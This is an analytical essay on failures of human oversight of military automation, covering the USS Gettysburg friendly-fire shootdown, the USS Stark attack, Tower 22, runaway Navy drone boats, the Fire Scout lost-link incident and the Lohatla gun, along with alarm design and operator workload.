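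The investigators blamed the breakdown in communication on poor cohesion between the commanders and too little joint training. The division of roles probably made it worse. The Gettysburg was the group's air-defence commander, so officers on the carrier would have expected its crew to know best what was in the air. It had also been shooting down real missiles and drones, so another launch would not have seemed strange. To object, the battle watch captain had to decide quickly that the Gettysburg's specialists were wrong.

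A prompt order could have prevented only the second shot, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. No further harm occurred in the remaining four minutes, but the crew had already targeted a third jet. The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), but a minute is very little time to do that. The investigators also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. This finding is more convincing, because the sailors had weeks to deal with the IFF faults and several hours to tell the cruiser which jets were still in the air.

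### Automation bias, failed backups and neglect

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias, but it is less obvious than in the Tornado case, where the Patriot computer labelled the jet as a missile. The Gettysburg's screens showed only "unknown" contacts, and the crew took them for threats, probably because they had just fought off a missile attack. They wrongly treated the lack of a friendly symbol as evidence of a threat, when, according to The Washington Times, they should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly.

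Not everyone who made that mistake was biased. A sailor who had watched IFF fail repeatedly had good reason to doubt a missing IFF reply. Someone who had just come on watch and hadn't been told about the malfunction had much less reason to doubt it, and in that case the failure was in the handover.

If Eyer is right about the software, much of the redundancy was useless, because a common-cause failure in one program could affect the operator's IFF display, the automatic check before launch, the Link 16 position reports and the electronic-warfare reports. The ship's radar and the Hawkeye were better backups. Their problems seem to have been separate, and the crew chose when to land the helicopter.

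Even independent backups give little protection if nobody repairs them. Suppose a ship has four independent sources, each out of action 10% of the time. All four will be out together 0.01% of the time. If the crew lets faults linger until each source is out half the time, that rises to about 6% (0.5⁴). Somebody therefore needs to keep count of the sources that still work, and nobody on the Gettysburg seems to have done so. A captain who knew that most of his sources were unreliable could have insisted on a voice check with the carrier before firing at an unknown contact, at least when he had time.

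The clearest neglect was on the carrier. The battle watch captain had reports of a friendly-fire incident and gave no order, and the strike group's staff had let the IFF failures continue for weeks. People on the cruiser were neglectful only if they heard a call to cease fire and ignored it. The electronic-warfare operator and the person who spoke up on the radio both acted on what they knew, though Eyer thinks either might have prevented the disaster by being more forceful.

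None of this applies to the software faults that, according to Eyer, nobody had disclosed to the ship. The crew could not allow for faults they had never heard of, so NAVSEA and the companies that build Aegis are responsible for those.

### The captain's responsibility

The investigation judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and added that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shootdown. It also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation.

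These findings are compatible, but the case against the captain depends on which information counts as available to him. The investigators judged his decision against the "totality of information available", which seems to include information that was somewhere on his ship but never reached him. He was plainly wrong to fire by that standard. The case is weaker if he is judged only on what was in front of him, because he had unidentified contacts, a crew who took them for missiles, and little time.

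The investigators said the captain could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of proficiency before that night. A captain is responsible for knowing whether his ship's IFF works, and this is a better reason to blame him than the decision he made in the last minute.

More than 30 American surface warships fought in the region over about two years, and the Navy found that the IFF fault was not limited to cruisers. But Business Insider describes the Gettysburg's shootdown as the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea fighting. This suggests that something about the ship and its strike group mattered, as well as the software. The evidence is weak, because other ships may have had the fault less often or may never have had jets returning so soon after an attack.

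Eyer had feared that the Navy would blame only Hodges, as a "sacrificial captain", which would have left the same fault on other ships. The published findings are fairer than he expected. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group.

The Navy redacted the names and any punishments, so it is harder to tell whether the consequences were as widely shared. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, at what The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. Accounts by the jet's crew had already appeared on social media. The investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed accountable and that nothing was being done to prevent a repeat.

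### The repairs and their results

The Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete an extensive modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. A Navy officer told reporters that when the Navy looked into the IFF fault, it found the problem "across the board".

The Navy then worked with its contractors on corrections, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies. It also began 15 training initiatives under its surface-warfare development center. Breaking Defense reports that a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for incorporating lessons from accidents into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the investigation report to dozens of Navy units and commands.

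There is little public evidence on how well any of this has worked. Military Embedded Systems reported in 2026 that Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the Navy's combat-systems programmes, said software improvements were reaching deployed ships faster than ever. That is encouraging, but he was describing his own programme, and a fast update can still contain faults. The Navy has apparently published no figures on how often IFF fails now or how often crews notice.

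Later shootdowns also don't show whether the repairs worked, because other aircraft reportedly shot down the US jets lost to friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* attributes three losses in March to at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft wrongly targeted an F-16 on 4 December.

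The best independent evidence comes from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, and is less reassuring than Dickinson's remarks. DOT&E reported for the 2025 fiscal year that tests were still raising concerns about the stability of Aegis software and the reliability of its hardware, in both the display system and the SPY-1 radar. An operator needs the display and the radar to identify an aircraft, though these concerns are separate from the IFF fault. The Navy expects to finish the current round of tests in the 2027 fiscal year, and DOT&E's report on them will be classified.

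## The USS Stark in 1987: a defensive weapon left on standby

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 American sailors. The pilot apparently mistook the ship for an Iranian one. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. The crew fired no other weapon, although their radar had picked up the jet about eleven minutes before the first missile hit. They thus failed to protect their own ship, whereas the danger in the Gettysburg shootdown was to friendly pilots and came from a delayed cease-fire.

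### Eleven minutes from detection to impact

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in declassified form. His team reconstructed the evening from testimony and recorded radio traffic. The times below are approximate, and distances are in nautical miles. The first and last distances come from a 1988 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

| Local time | The jet | The crew |
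|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Flying south over the northern Gulf | Captain Glenn Brindel told the tactical action officer to watch it closely |
| 20:50 | Still approaching | The sailor who operated the Phalanx left for the toilet |
| 20:58 | About 70 miles away | Radar picked up the jet; around the same time, the captain went to his cabin |
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | A radar operator asked to send a warning; the tactical action officer said, "No, wait" |
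| 21:05 | Turned towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody noticed the turn |
| 21:07 | Fired the first missile at 22.5 miles | The tactical action officer noticed the turn and sent for the captain, but nobody could reach him |
| 21:08 | Fired the second missile | Sent two radio warnings and armed the chaff launchers, which release decoys |
| 21:09 | Missiles hit 20 to 30 seconds apart | A lookout reported an incoming missile, but the tactical action officer never got the report |

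Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, ran the combat information center. He and his team expected the jet to pass at least 11 miles away and were preparing to collect data for a report on the encounter. Another American warship, the USS Coontz, had been announcing by radio that the jet was flying a "ship attack profile", the pattern Iraqi pilots used when hunting ships. At 21:02 a radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four miles.

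Two weapons stations were unstaffed. The Phalanx operator had a senior technician's permission to leave, but neither officer in charge knew he had gone. After 14 minutes, the technician sent somebody to look for him. An ensign was responsible for the weapons control console while also supervising the center. When he went to use the console at 21:07, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair.

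The second-in-command had come in three minutes earlier to discuss administrative matters. He had written authority to take over from Moncrief in an emergency, but he did not ask about the jet and saw nothing wrong with how the others were handling it, so having another qualified person there made no difference.

Brindel, the captain, also thought he had set a higher level of readiness than Moncrief and the ensign believed he had. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, this is why the ensign had not already started up the weapons console. Nobody told Brindel when the ship's own radar detected the jet.

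### The gun and the silent alarm

Accounts differ on which mode the Phalanx was in during the attack. Three days afterward, Brindel told reporters that the crew were switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Moncrief put it on standby at 21:08. Sharp's team found that it was on standby during the entire attack. Their account is the most reliable of the three because they had questioned the crew under formal procedures and examined the equipment's status.

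The gun also had a badly connected wire, which made it fail one of its tests intermittently. Brindel knew about the fault but did not report it formally, because he had heard that the gun would still work in an emergency mode and that a replacement part was on order. The crew had not fired the gun since 22 March and were overdue for a test-firing. They wrongly believed that they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas.

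Switching the Phalanx to automatic might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in near the edge of its field of fire, and the Stark never turned to give it a clearer shot. According to Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), the House Armed Services Committee concluded that nothing the crew could have done would have ruled out a hit. But the committee thought an earlier warning to the pilot and a turn broadside to the jet would have improved their chances.

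The ship's SLQ-32, a system that detects the radar signals of incoming missiles, should have given another warning. Its main operator had turned off the audible alarm. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, he said it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. The system could still have warned him with a missile symbol on his screen, but neither he nor the second operator saw one. The system's stored descriptions of missiles may have been flawed or out of date, so the alarm might have stayed silent even if he had left it on.

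### Reasons to keep them off

Brindel said he normally kept the Phalanx out of automatic because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. His fear was sensible, since in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and has only seconds to stop a mistake. However, an industry source told the Associated Press that a crew could set the gun to react only to objects moving as fast as a rocket (Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). Other sources said that in manual mode the gun would not fire but should still track objects and sound alarms. If they were right, a crew worried about accidental firing could have used manual mode and still been warned of threats. With the gun on standby, the crew apparently lost much of that warning too.

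The crew also had reasons to think the jet was harmless. The United States treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. Iraqi pilots had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Brindel later said that senior officials had urged extreme restraint after an American ship nearly shot down an airliner, which he recalled happening in 1985. The Navy did not immediately confirm that story. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Brindel suggested that the Stark's fate had probably influenced the Vincennes's captain. He had an interest in saying so, but each disaster could plausibly have made commanders more prone to the opposite mistake.

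Restraint does not explain why the Stark's crew waited to use the radio. They had been briefed that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger, and that they should identify themselves to unknown aircraft. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage fighter had approached another ship, the Coontz. When it came within 39 miles, the Coontz's crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards them. None of these steps would have harmed an airliner. Moncrief could have taken the first one at 43 miles, when he was asked whether to radio the aircraft, but he answered "No, wait".

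### Long watches and rare events

In 1943 the British military commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). He had people watch a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

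Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe two possible explanations for such a fall. An observer may become worse at telling a target from a non-target, or may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Rest may help with the first problem, but a rested operator who expects a reprimand for false reports may still stay silent.

Moncrief had been on watch for more than an hour, so fading attention may help to explain why he missed the turn. It explains much less about why he refused to send a warning. He knew where the jet was, and an operator was following it continuously, but he misjudged what it would do.

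People also miss targets because targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when experimenters cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. One reason is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and answer too quickly. Another is that their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the main cause, based on tests of 60 people.

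The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second person searching alongside the first. The only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right, but this also produced more false alarms.

These experiments used pictures, and a jet on a radar screen is much easier to find than a knife in a crowded suitcase, so they are relevant to the Stark mainly for what they show about expectation. After hundreds of Iraqi flights without an attack on an American warship, experience gave Moncrief little reason to expect this one to be different. The warnings he had received did give him a reason, but he had to weigh them against that record.

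### Why nearly every alarm can be false

Developers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, because a missed threat can kill people and a false alarm seems only to waste time. But *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that operators who hear many false alarms trust the system less, respond more slowly and sometimes stop responding, a pattern psychologists call the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

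Suppose that one track in 1,000 is a threat. An alarm catches 99% of threats but also sounds for 5% of harmless tracks. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019, or about 2%

A crew that handles 1,000 tracks a day would hear roughly 51 alarms, of which one, on average, would be real. So few would be real because threats are rare, as was the case with the Patriot's false missile tracks in 2003.

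A less sensitive alarm may protect the crew better if they take it more seriously. The table compares a more sensitive alarm with a less sensitive one over 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are threats. The percentages of alarms that operators act on are invented.

| | Sensitive alarm | Stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that set it off | 99 | 90 |
| Harmless tracks that set it off | 4,995 (5%) | About 500 (0.5%) |
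| Chance that an alarm is real | 2% | 15% |
| Alarms that operators act on | 50% | 90% |
| Threats that operators act on | About 50 | 81 |

The stricter alarm misses nine more threats, but operators respond to 31 more. The evidence on false alarms is mixed, so developers would need to measure how real crews respond before relying on such a gain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) cites driving experiments in which people responded about equally often to warning systems with different false-alarm rates. In one experiment, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system did not depend on it when it missed a hazard.

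An alarm that has only a 2% chance of being real is still useful, because a threat is about 20 times as likely after it sounds as before. If a first check, such as a radio call to the pilot, takes one minute, the crew in the example would spend 51 minutes a day on these checks, which several people on a ship could share. Switching off the alarm removes this work, but the operator then hears nothing whether the sky is empty or a missile is coming.

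### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The base had nothing that could shoot the drone down, only electronic systems for disabling drones or pushing them off course. The crew could also have ordered everyone to take cover, but did not do so until after the explosion.

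A day later, two unnamed officials said the crew might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to the base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). Horton, Nakashima and Oakford later reported, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, that according to the military's initial assessment, nobody had detected the drone, probably because it flew low.

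According to The Washington Post (2025), the Army's later investigation did not confirm the mistaken identity. The newspaper obtained a copy of the report, but the Army had withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At about 5:31 a.m., an unknown object appeared on the crew's radar screen, approaching from the south. The crew were distracted by the American drone, which they and their surveillance camera were following as it landed. Nobody assessed the object as a threat, and the attack drone struck four minutes later. The soldiers told investigators that they had not seen the attack drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

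About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a report that militias on social media were discussing an attack. The second-in-command told the crew to "stay vigilant", but their radars could not classify an object as a drone, and the crew were exhausted from 12-hour night shifts. An enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew did not feel they had the authority to make important decisions, whereas the man who said "No, wait" on the Stark did have that authority.

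The Army later cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. These changes address the causes its investigators found, but there is little public evidence of how well they worked. Another drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and in August Senator Tammy Baldwin was still asking the military to publish its investigation (Baldwin (2026)).

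### Negligence or a predictable failure?

Sharp blamed the Stark's officers, concluding in his report that the ship's combat system could have defended her if the crew had used it properly. He accused Brindel of "laxness" (Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*) and recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso reprimanded them instead, and both left the Navy. Kelso's reasons were that the attack was unexpected, the two men had been heroic in saving the ship, and long trials would distress the families and the crew (Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*). Only the first reason bears on whether they were at fault before the missiles hit.

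Brindel admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but mainly blamed radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised" (Associated Press' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*). Navy trials off Puerto Rico three days before the attack give his claim some support. The defenders at times lost track of simulated Exocets, and one of the ships was of the Stark's class. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended him on different grounds, arguing that pilots had often locked their radars onto American ships and then veered away, and that Brindel would have had only about 60 seconds to respond even if the Stark's radar had detected the missiles.

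The 60-second argument is valid for the period after launch, but it is no excuse for the nine minutes before launch, when the crew were already tracking the jet, or for the eight weeks in which nobody test-fired the Phalanx.

To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a court must find the required intent or knowledge, called the mental element. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, cites the legal scholar Marta Bo's works on this mental element and on criminal responsibility for failing to stop autonomous weapons, and considers an operator whose weapon wrongly targets civilians. If the operator notices the mistake and deliberately lets the attack continue, a war-crimes conviction is easy to imagine. An operator who trusts the machine and never notices may lack the required mental element, even if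 a more careful person would have seen the error.

In the second case, a failure that is not culpable enough to be a war crime may still be a breach of duty, and the people who designed the system or wrote the rota may share the blame. The crew of the Stark could not have faced a war-crimes charge for failing to defend themselves, so the Navy charged the two officers with dereliction of duty. Coco recommends legal, organisational and technical measures against overtrust.

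A failure to act is more likely to be negligent if the person had the information, the time, a working means and the authority to act. It is more likely to be a predictable result of design if other competent people would probably have done the same. By these standards, Moncrief was at fault for refusing to let the crew send a radio warning. He had what he needed, and the Coontz's crew had acted in similar circumstances, although one other crew is limited evidence. His mistake is understandable, and he is less to blame, because he expected the jet to fly past.

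The Phalanx operator deserves little blame for going to the toilet with permission. Anyone planning a watch should expect that and provide a replacement. The sailor who silenced the alarm had a practical reason, though he would be more at fault if he told nobody. An alarm that its users regularly turn off has a design problem, and the developer can fix it only if somebody reports it. Brindel is harder to excuse, because he knew about the faulty gun and had weeks to test it and make sure his officers understood how ready the ship was meant to be.

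At Tower 22, four officers faced disciplinary action, and investigators faulted the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk". Yet four months earlier, Army Central, the command above them, had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones, because it had only one available and troops in the United States needed it for training. Army Central also refused a request for a better radar. The watch crew should still have sounded the alarm to take cover, since a false alarm would only have disturbed the base's sleep. But other people chose the crew's radar and the length of their shifts, and those people had more than the crew's four minutes to think about the danger.

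## Drone boats, a drone helicopter and an automatic gun: when operators cannot stop the machine in time

The Stark's crew had several minutes to act and used them badly. In 2025 a towboat captain in California had no control over the drone boat that capsized his vessel. To stop a machine that moves or fires by itself, somebody has to notice the problem, understand it, and have a working way to stop the machine and enough time to use it. At least one of these was missing in several accidents, none of which began with a human decision to attack: US Navy drone boats crashed in tests, a Navy drone helicopter flew towards Washington in 2010, and a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers in 2007.

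### The drone boats off California

The boats were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of air and sea drones quickly. BlackSea Technologies makes one type, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), but other companies supply the software that lets it steer itself.

On 23 June 2025, towboats were pulling GARCs out of Channel Islands Harbor. The crews were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the safety lock on a boat running L3Harris software, and its autonomy mode came on. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, a sensible rule in open water but one it could not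 obey while tied to a towboat.

The drone sped off, repeatedly accelerating and slowing, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The drone then turned back towards the captain in the water, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain put his vessel in the drone's way, and a third towboat picked up the first captain. The episode lasted about three minutes.

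The operator on the dock, who could send the drone commands, had unlocked it by mistake. The captain could see the danger but could not control the drone. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Navy had halted the activity for a safety review and was adding procedures (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). Engineers later fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee. Manson calls the error a "fat-finger mistake", but the design was also at fault, because one mistaken message was enough to unlock a boat under tow. The button addresses that problem, but a towboat captain would also need a way to shut the drone down.

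In July, boats built by BlackSea and its rival Saronic collided in another test. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. David Jeans of Reuters, who obtained videos of the crash, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. It isn't publicly known whether anyone tried to stop the second boat.

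The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. It gave no public reason, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused the collision. The Navy unit that buys the boats also came under review. But the Navy also faced pressure to move faster. Congressional auditors warned in March 2025 that without "rapid action" the Navy might not meet the fleet's urgent needs (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

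In the summer of 2025, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. About a year later, the US military used three Saronic boats to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, according to *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026). Successful missions are poor evidence that operators can stop a faulty boat, because the operators may never have needed to stop one.

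### Fire Scout

On 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight, operators at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound uncrewed helicopter made by Northrop Grumman. FlightGlobal reports that the helicopter should have returned to base but flew northwest. It covered 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

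The operators had been without control of the helicopter for about 20 minutes, according to a news item reproduced in Grams luftfartsblogg's *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010). The distance it flew in that time implies a speed of about 69 miles per hour. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman who put the helicopter about 40 miles from Washington. At that speed, it could have reached the city in roughly another 35 minutes by flying straight there. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports no conflicts with crewed aircraft.

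The Navy found a software fault, corrected it and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a user's action also contributed. The second ground station was useful redundancy because whatever cut off the first did not also disable the second, but it came into use too late to keep the helicopter out of restricted airspace.

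### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a computerised 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired on South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, killing nine and injuring fifteen. Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and that technicians had just finished repairing the one that malfunctioned (Mail & Guardian, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, 2007).

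An army spokesman initially assumed a mechanical problem, but ITWeb reported that the defence force was also investigating a possible software glitch. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) repeated ITWeb's statements that the gun was "not designed for fully automatic control" and that Oerlikon had apparently played no part in its upgrades. A source quoted in MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* suspected shortcuts in testing those upgrades, because funding came year by year and programmes were often rushed. These reports gave no direct evidence of a software fault.

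In January 2008, a board of inquiry concluded that the cause was mechanical. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the board found a failure on gun 124 where the lever that selects hand or motor operation meets the traverse, the mechanism that turns the gun sideways. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also blamed a mechanical error and that both inquiries ruled out software and human negligence. A later inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns, which Army Technology describes as a design flaw.

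The mechanical explanation is therefore much stronger. If it is right, automation bias did not contribute to the deaths, and the gun may not have been operating automatically. But ten guns had broken pins and only one is known to have fired on soldiers, so something else probably went wrong too. The repair and a reported jam may have contributed, but the public accounts do not show whether or how either did.

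They also disagree about how long the gun fired. Lekota said an eighth of a second. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), the first newspaper report, describes an officer trying to stop the swinging gun while it emptied two 250-round magazines. Both cannot be right, since firing even 250 rounds in an eighth of a second would mean 2,000 rounds a second. If Lekota was right, nobody had time to react, but if the newspaper was right, the officer had time to try to stop the gun and could not.

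Earlier inspection could have helped in either case. In December 2007 the soldiers' union demanded that the army withdraw similar guns until independent experts had checked them (Sowetan, 2007). If ten of the 48 guns already had broken pins on the day of the accident, a line of eight chosen at random had about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

### Time available and time needed

The table separates the four questions for the people closest to each machine.

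| Machine and people | Noticed? | Understood? | Working way to stop it? | Enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed drone boat: towboat captain | Yes | Probably not fully, since the boat did not display its mode clearly | No | More time would not have helped without a control |
| July collision: test officials | Noticed the stalled boat | Still working on the fault | Unknown for the moving boat | Unknown |
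| Fire Scout: ground operators | Yes | Well enough to try another station | Only after switching stations | Enough to regain control, but not to prevent the airspace breach |
| Gun: soldiers nearby | Only if the firing lasted long enough | Unknown | No, by the newspaper's account | None, by Lekota's account |

An operator can prevent a collision only if the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, transmit a command and stop the machine is shorter than the time left before impact. For a moving vehicle, comparing distances is easier. Suppose a drone boat travelling at 15 metres per second (about 30 knots) is heading for a vessel 300 metres away. The operator takes five seconds to notice and four to decide, and the command takes one second to arrive. By then the boat has travelled 150 metres. If it slows steadily to a halt over six seconds, it covers another 45 metres and stops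 105 metres short of the vessel.

If the operator spends the first ten seconds looking at another boat, the drone needs 345 metres to stop and hits the vessel. In this example, a faster radio link would save less than a second, while an alarm that drew the operator's attention at once could save most of those ten seconds.

These numbers are invented, but some real delays are longer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that people may need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simplified conditions. At 15 metres per second, a boat would travel 300 metres in that time. Pressing a stop button should be quicker than taking over the steering, but the operator still has to realise that the boat must be stopped.

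### Lost-link behaviour and emergency stops

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle does automatically when it loses its control signal, such as returning to base, circling, landing or stopping. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who told The New York Times that Fire Scout should have returned immediately to the airfield and landed. This protection depends on the vehicle's own software, and the operator cannot correct a mistake until the link comes back.

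Stopping automatically can also be dangerous. In May 2025, Navy personnel were trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software when more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The link to the boats may still have been working. The idle boats drifted, creating a hazard for other vessels, and crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. A Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes four sailors who warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

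The same danger appeared in a civilian accident on Lake Erie in August 2024, when a 45-foot pleasure boat collided with an uncrewed research boat that was automatically holding its position. Only about a foot of the research boat's hull showed above the water, and it could not sound a warning or avoid traffic by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the research boat's remote pilot had monitored it too passively for the conditions (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

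A vehicle that loses its link can also carry on with its mission. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested cooperating aircraft with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable (*GURU* (2026)). Such aircraft are harder to defeat by jamming, but their operators cannot call them back once the link is gone. With an armed vehicle, a human "on the loop" also cannot veto an attack. If the weapon needs approval for each attack, losing the link should keep it from firing.

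An emergency stop is a separate command or switch that cuts the engine or ends the flight. It can fail if the signal never arrives or the operator triggers it too late. It can also go off by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a Pentagon test report that a wire from an operator's headset pressed the space bar and started a Fire Scout's self-destruct sequence, though the blogger doubts that a single key could do this. Designers therefore have to make the control quick to use but hard to trigger by mistake. For a boat under tow, a guarded switch within reach of the towboat's captain would be safer than relying on someone ashore.

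Even a successful emergency stop may destroy the vehicle. A later Fire Scout could not lock on to the automatic landing system of the frigate USS Simpson. After several approaches, the operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and deliberately ditched it in the sea (NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*). In 2009 the Air Force had to bring down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan, according to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010). Bringing down an aircraft as a last resort requires a clear area below and, in the Reaper's case, another weapon close enough to use.

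### One person supervising many robots

Military drones have traditionally needed at least one operator each. DARPA's OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *GURU* cites a 2023 study of the programme's field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots, but that person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. There is less evidence at sea, where *Foundation models on the bridge* found no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions.

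Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot can work before it needs attention again, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it. If each boat needs five seconds of attention every minute, one person can in theory supervise twelve.

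This works only if the boats need help at different times. If a shared software fault affects all twelve at once, the operator reaches the last one after 55 seconds. At 15 metres per second, that boat has travelled 825 metres by then. The idled boats of May 2025 suggest that simultaneous failures are a realistic risk. A command that stops the whole group would be faster, but it could leave twelve boats adrift in a shipping lane.

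The number of robots an operator supervises can also change suddenly, for example when the operator takes over a colleague's vehicles. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such changes on 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

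Changes of two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy. When the number rose by eight or more, people did worse than when they had already been watching that many. Large decreases slightly improved accuracy. After small decreases, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, which suggests that some of the earlier strain remained.

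These results give a reason to hand over vehicles a few at a time when the situation allows. They are tentative because the participants were not military operators and Hunt and colleagues reported no tests of statistical significance. The seven-second clips were also too short to show how attention fades over a long watch. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could flag a missing drone automatically. An operator whose job is to decide which of twelve boats to stop, and how, would need to practise making those decisions, including when several boats fail at once.

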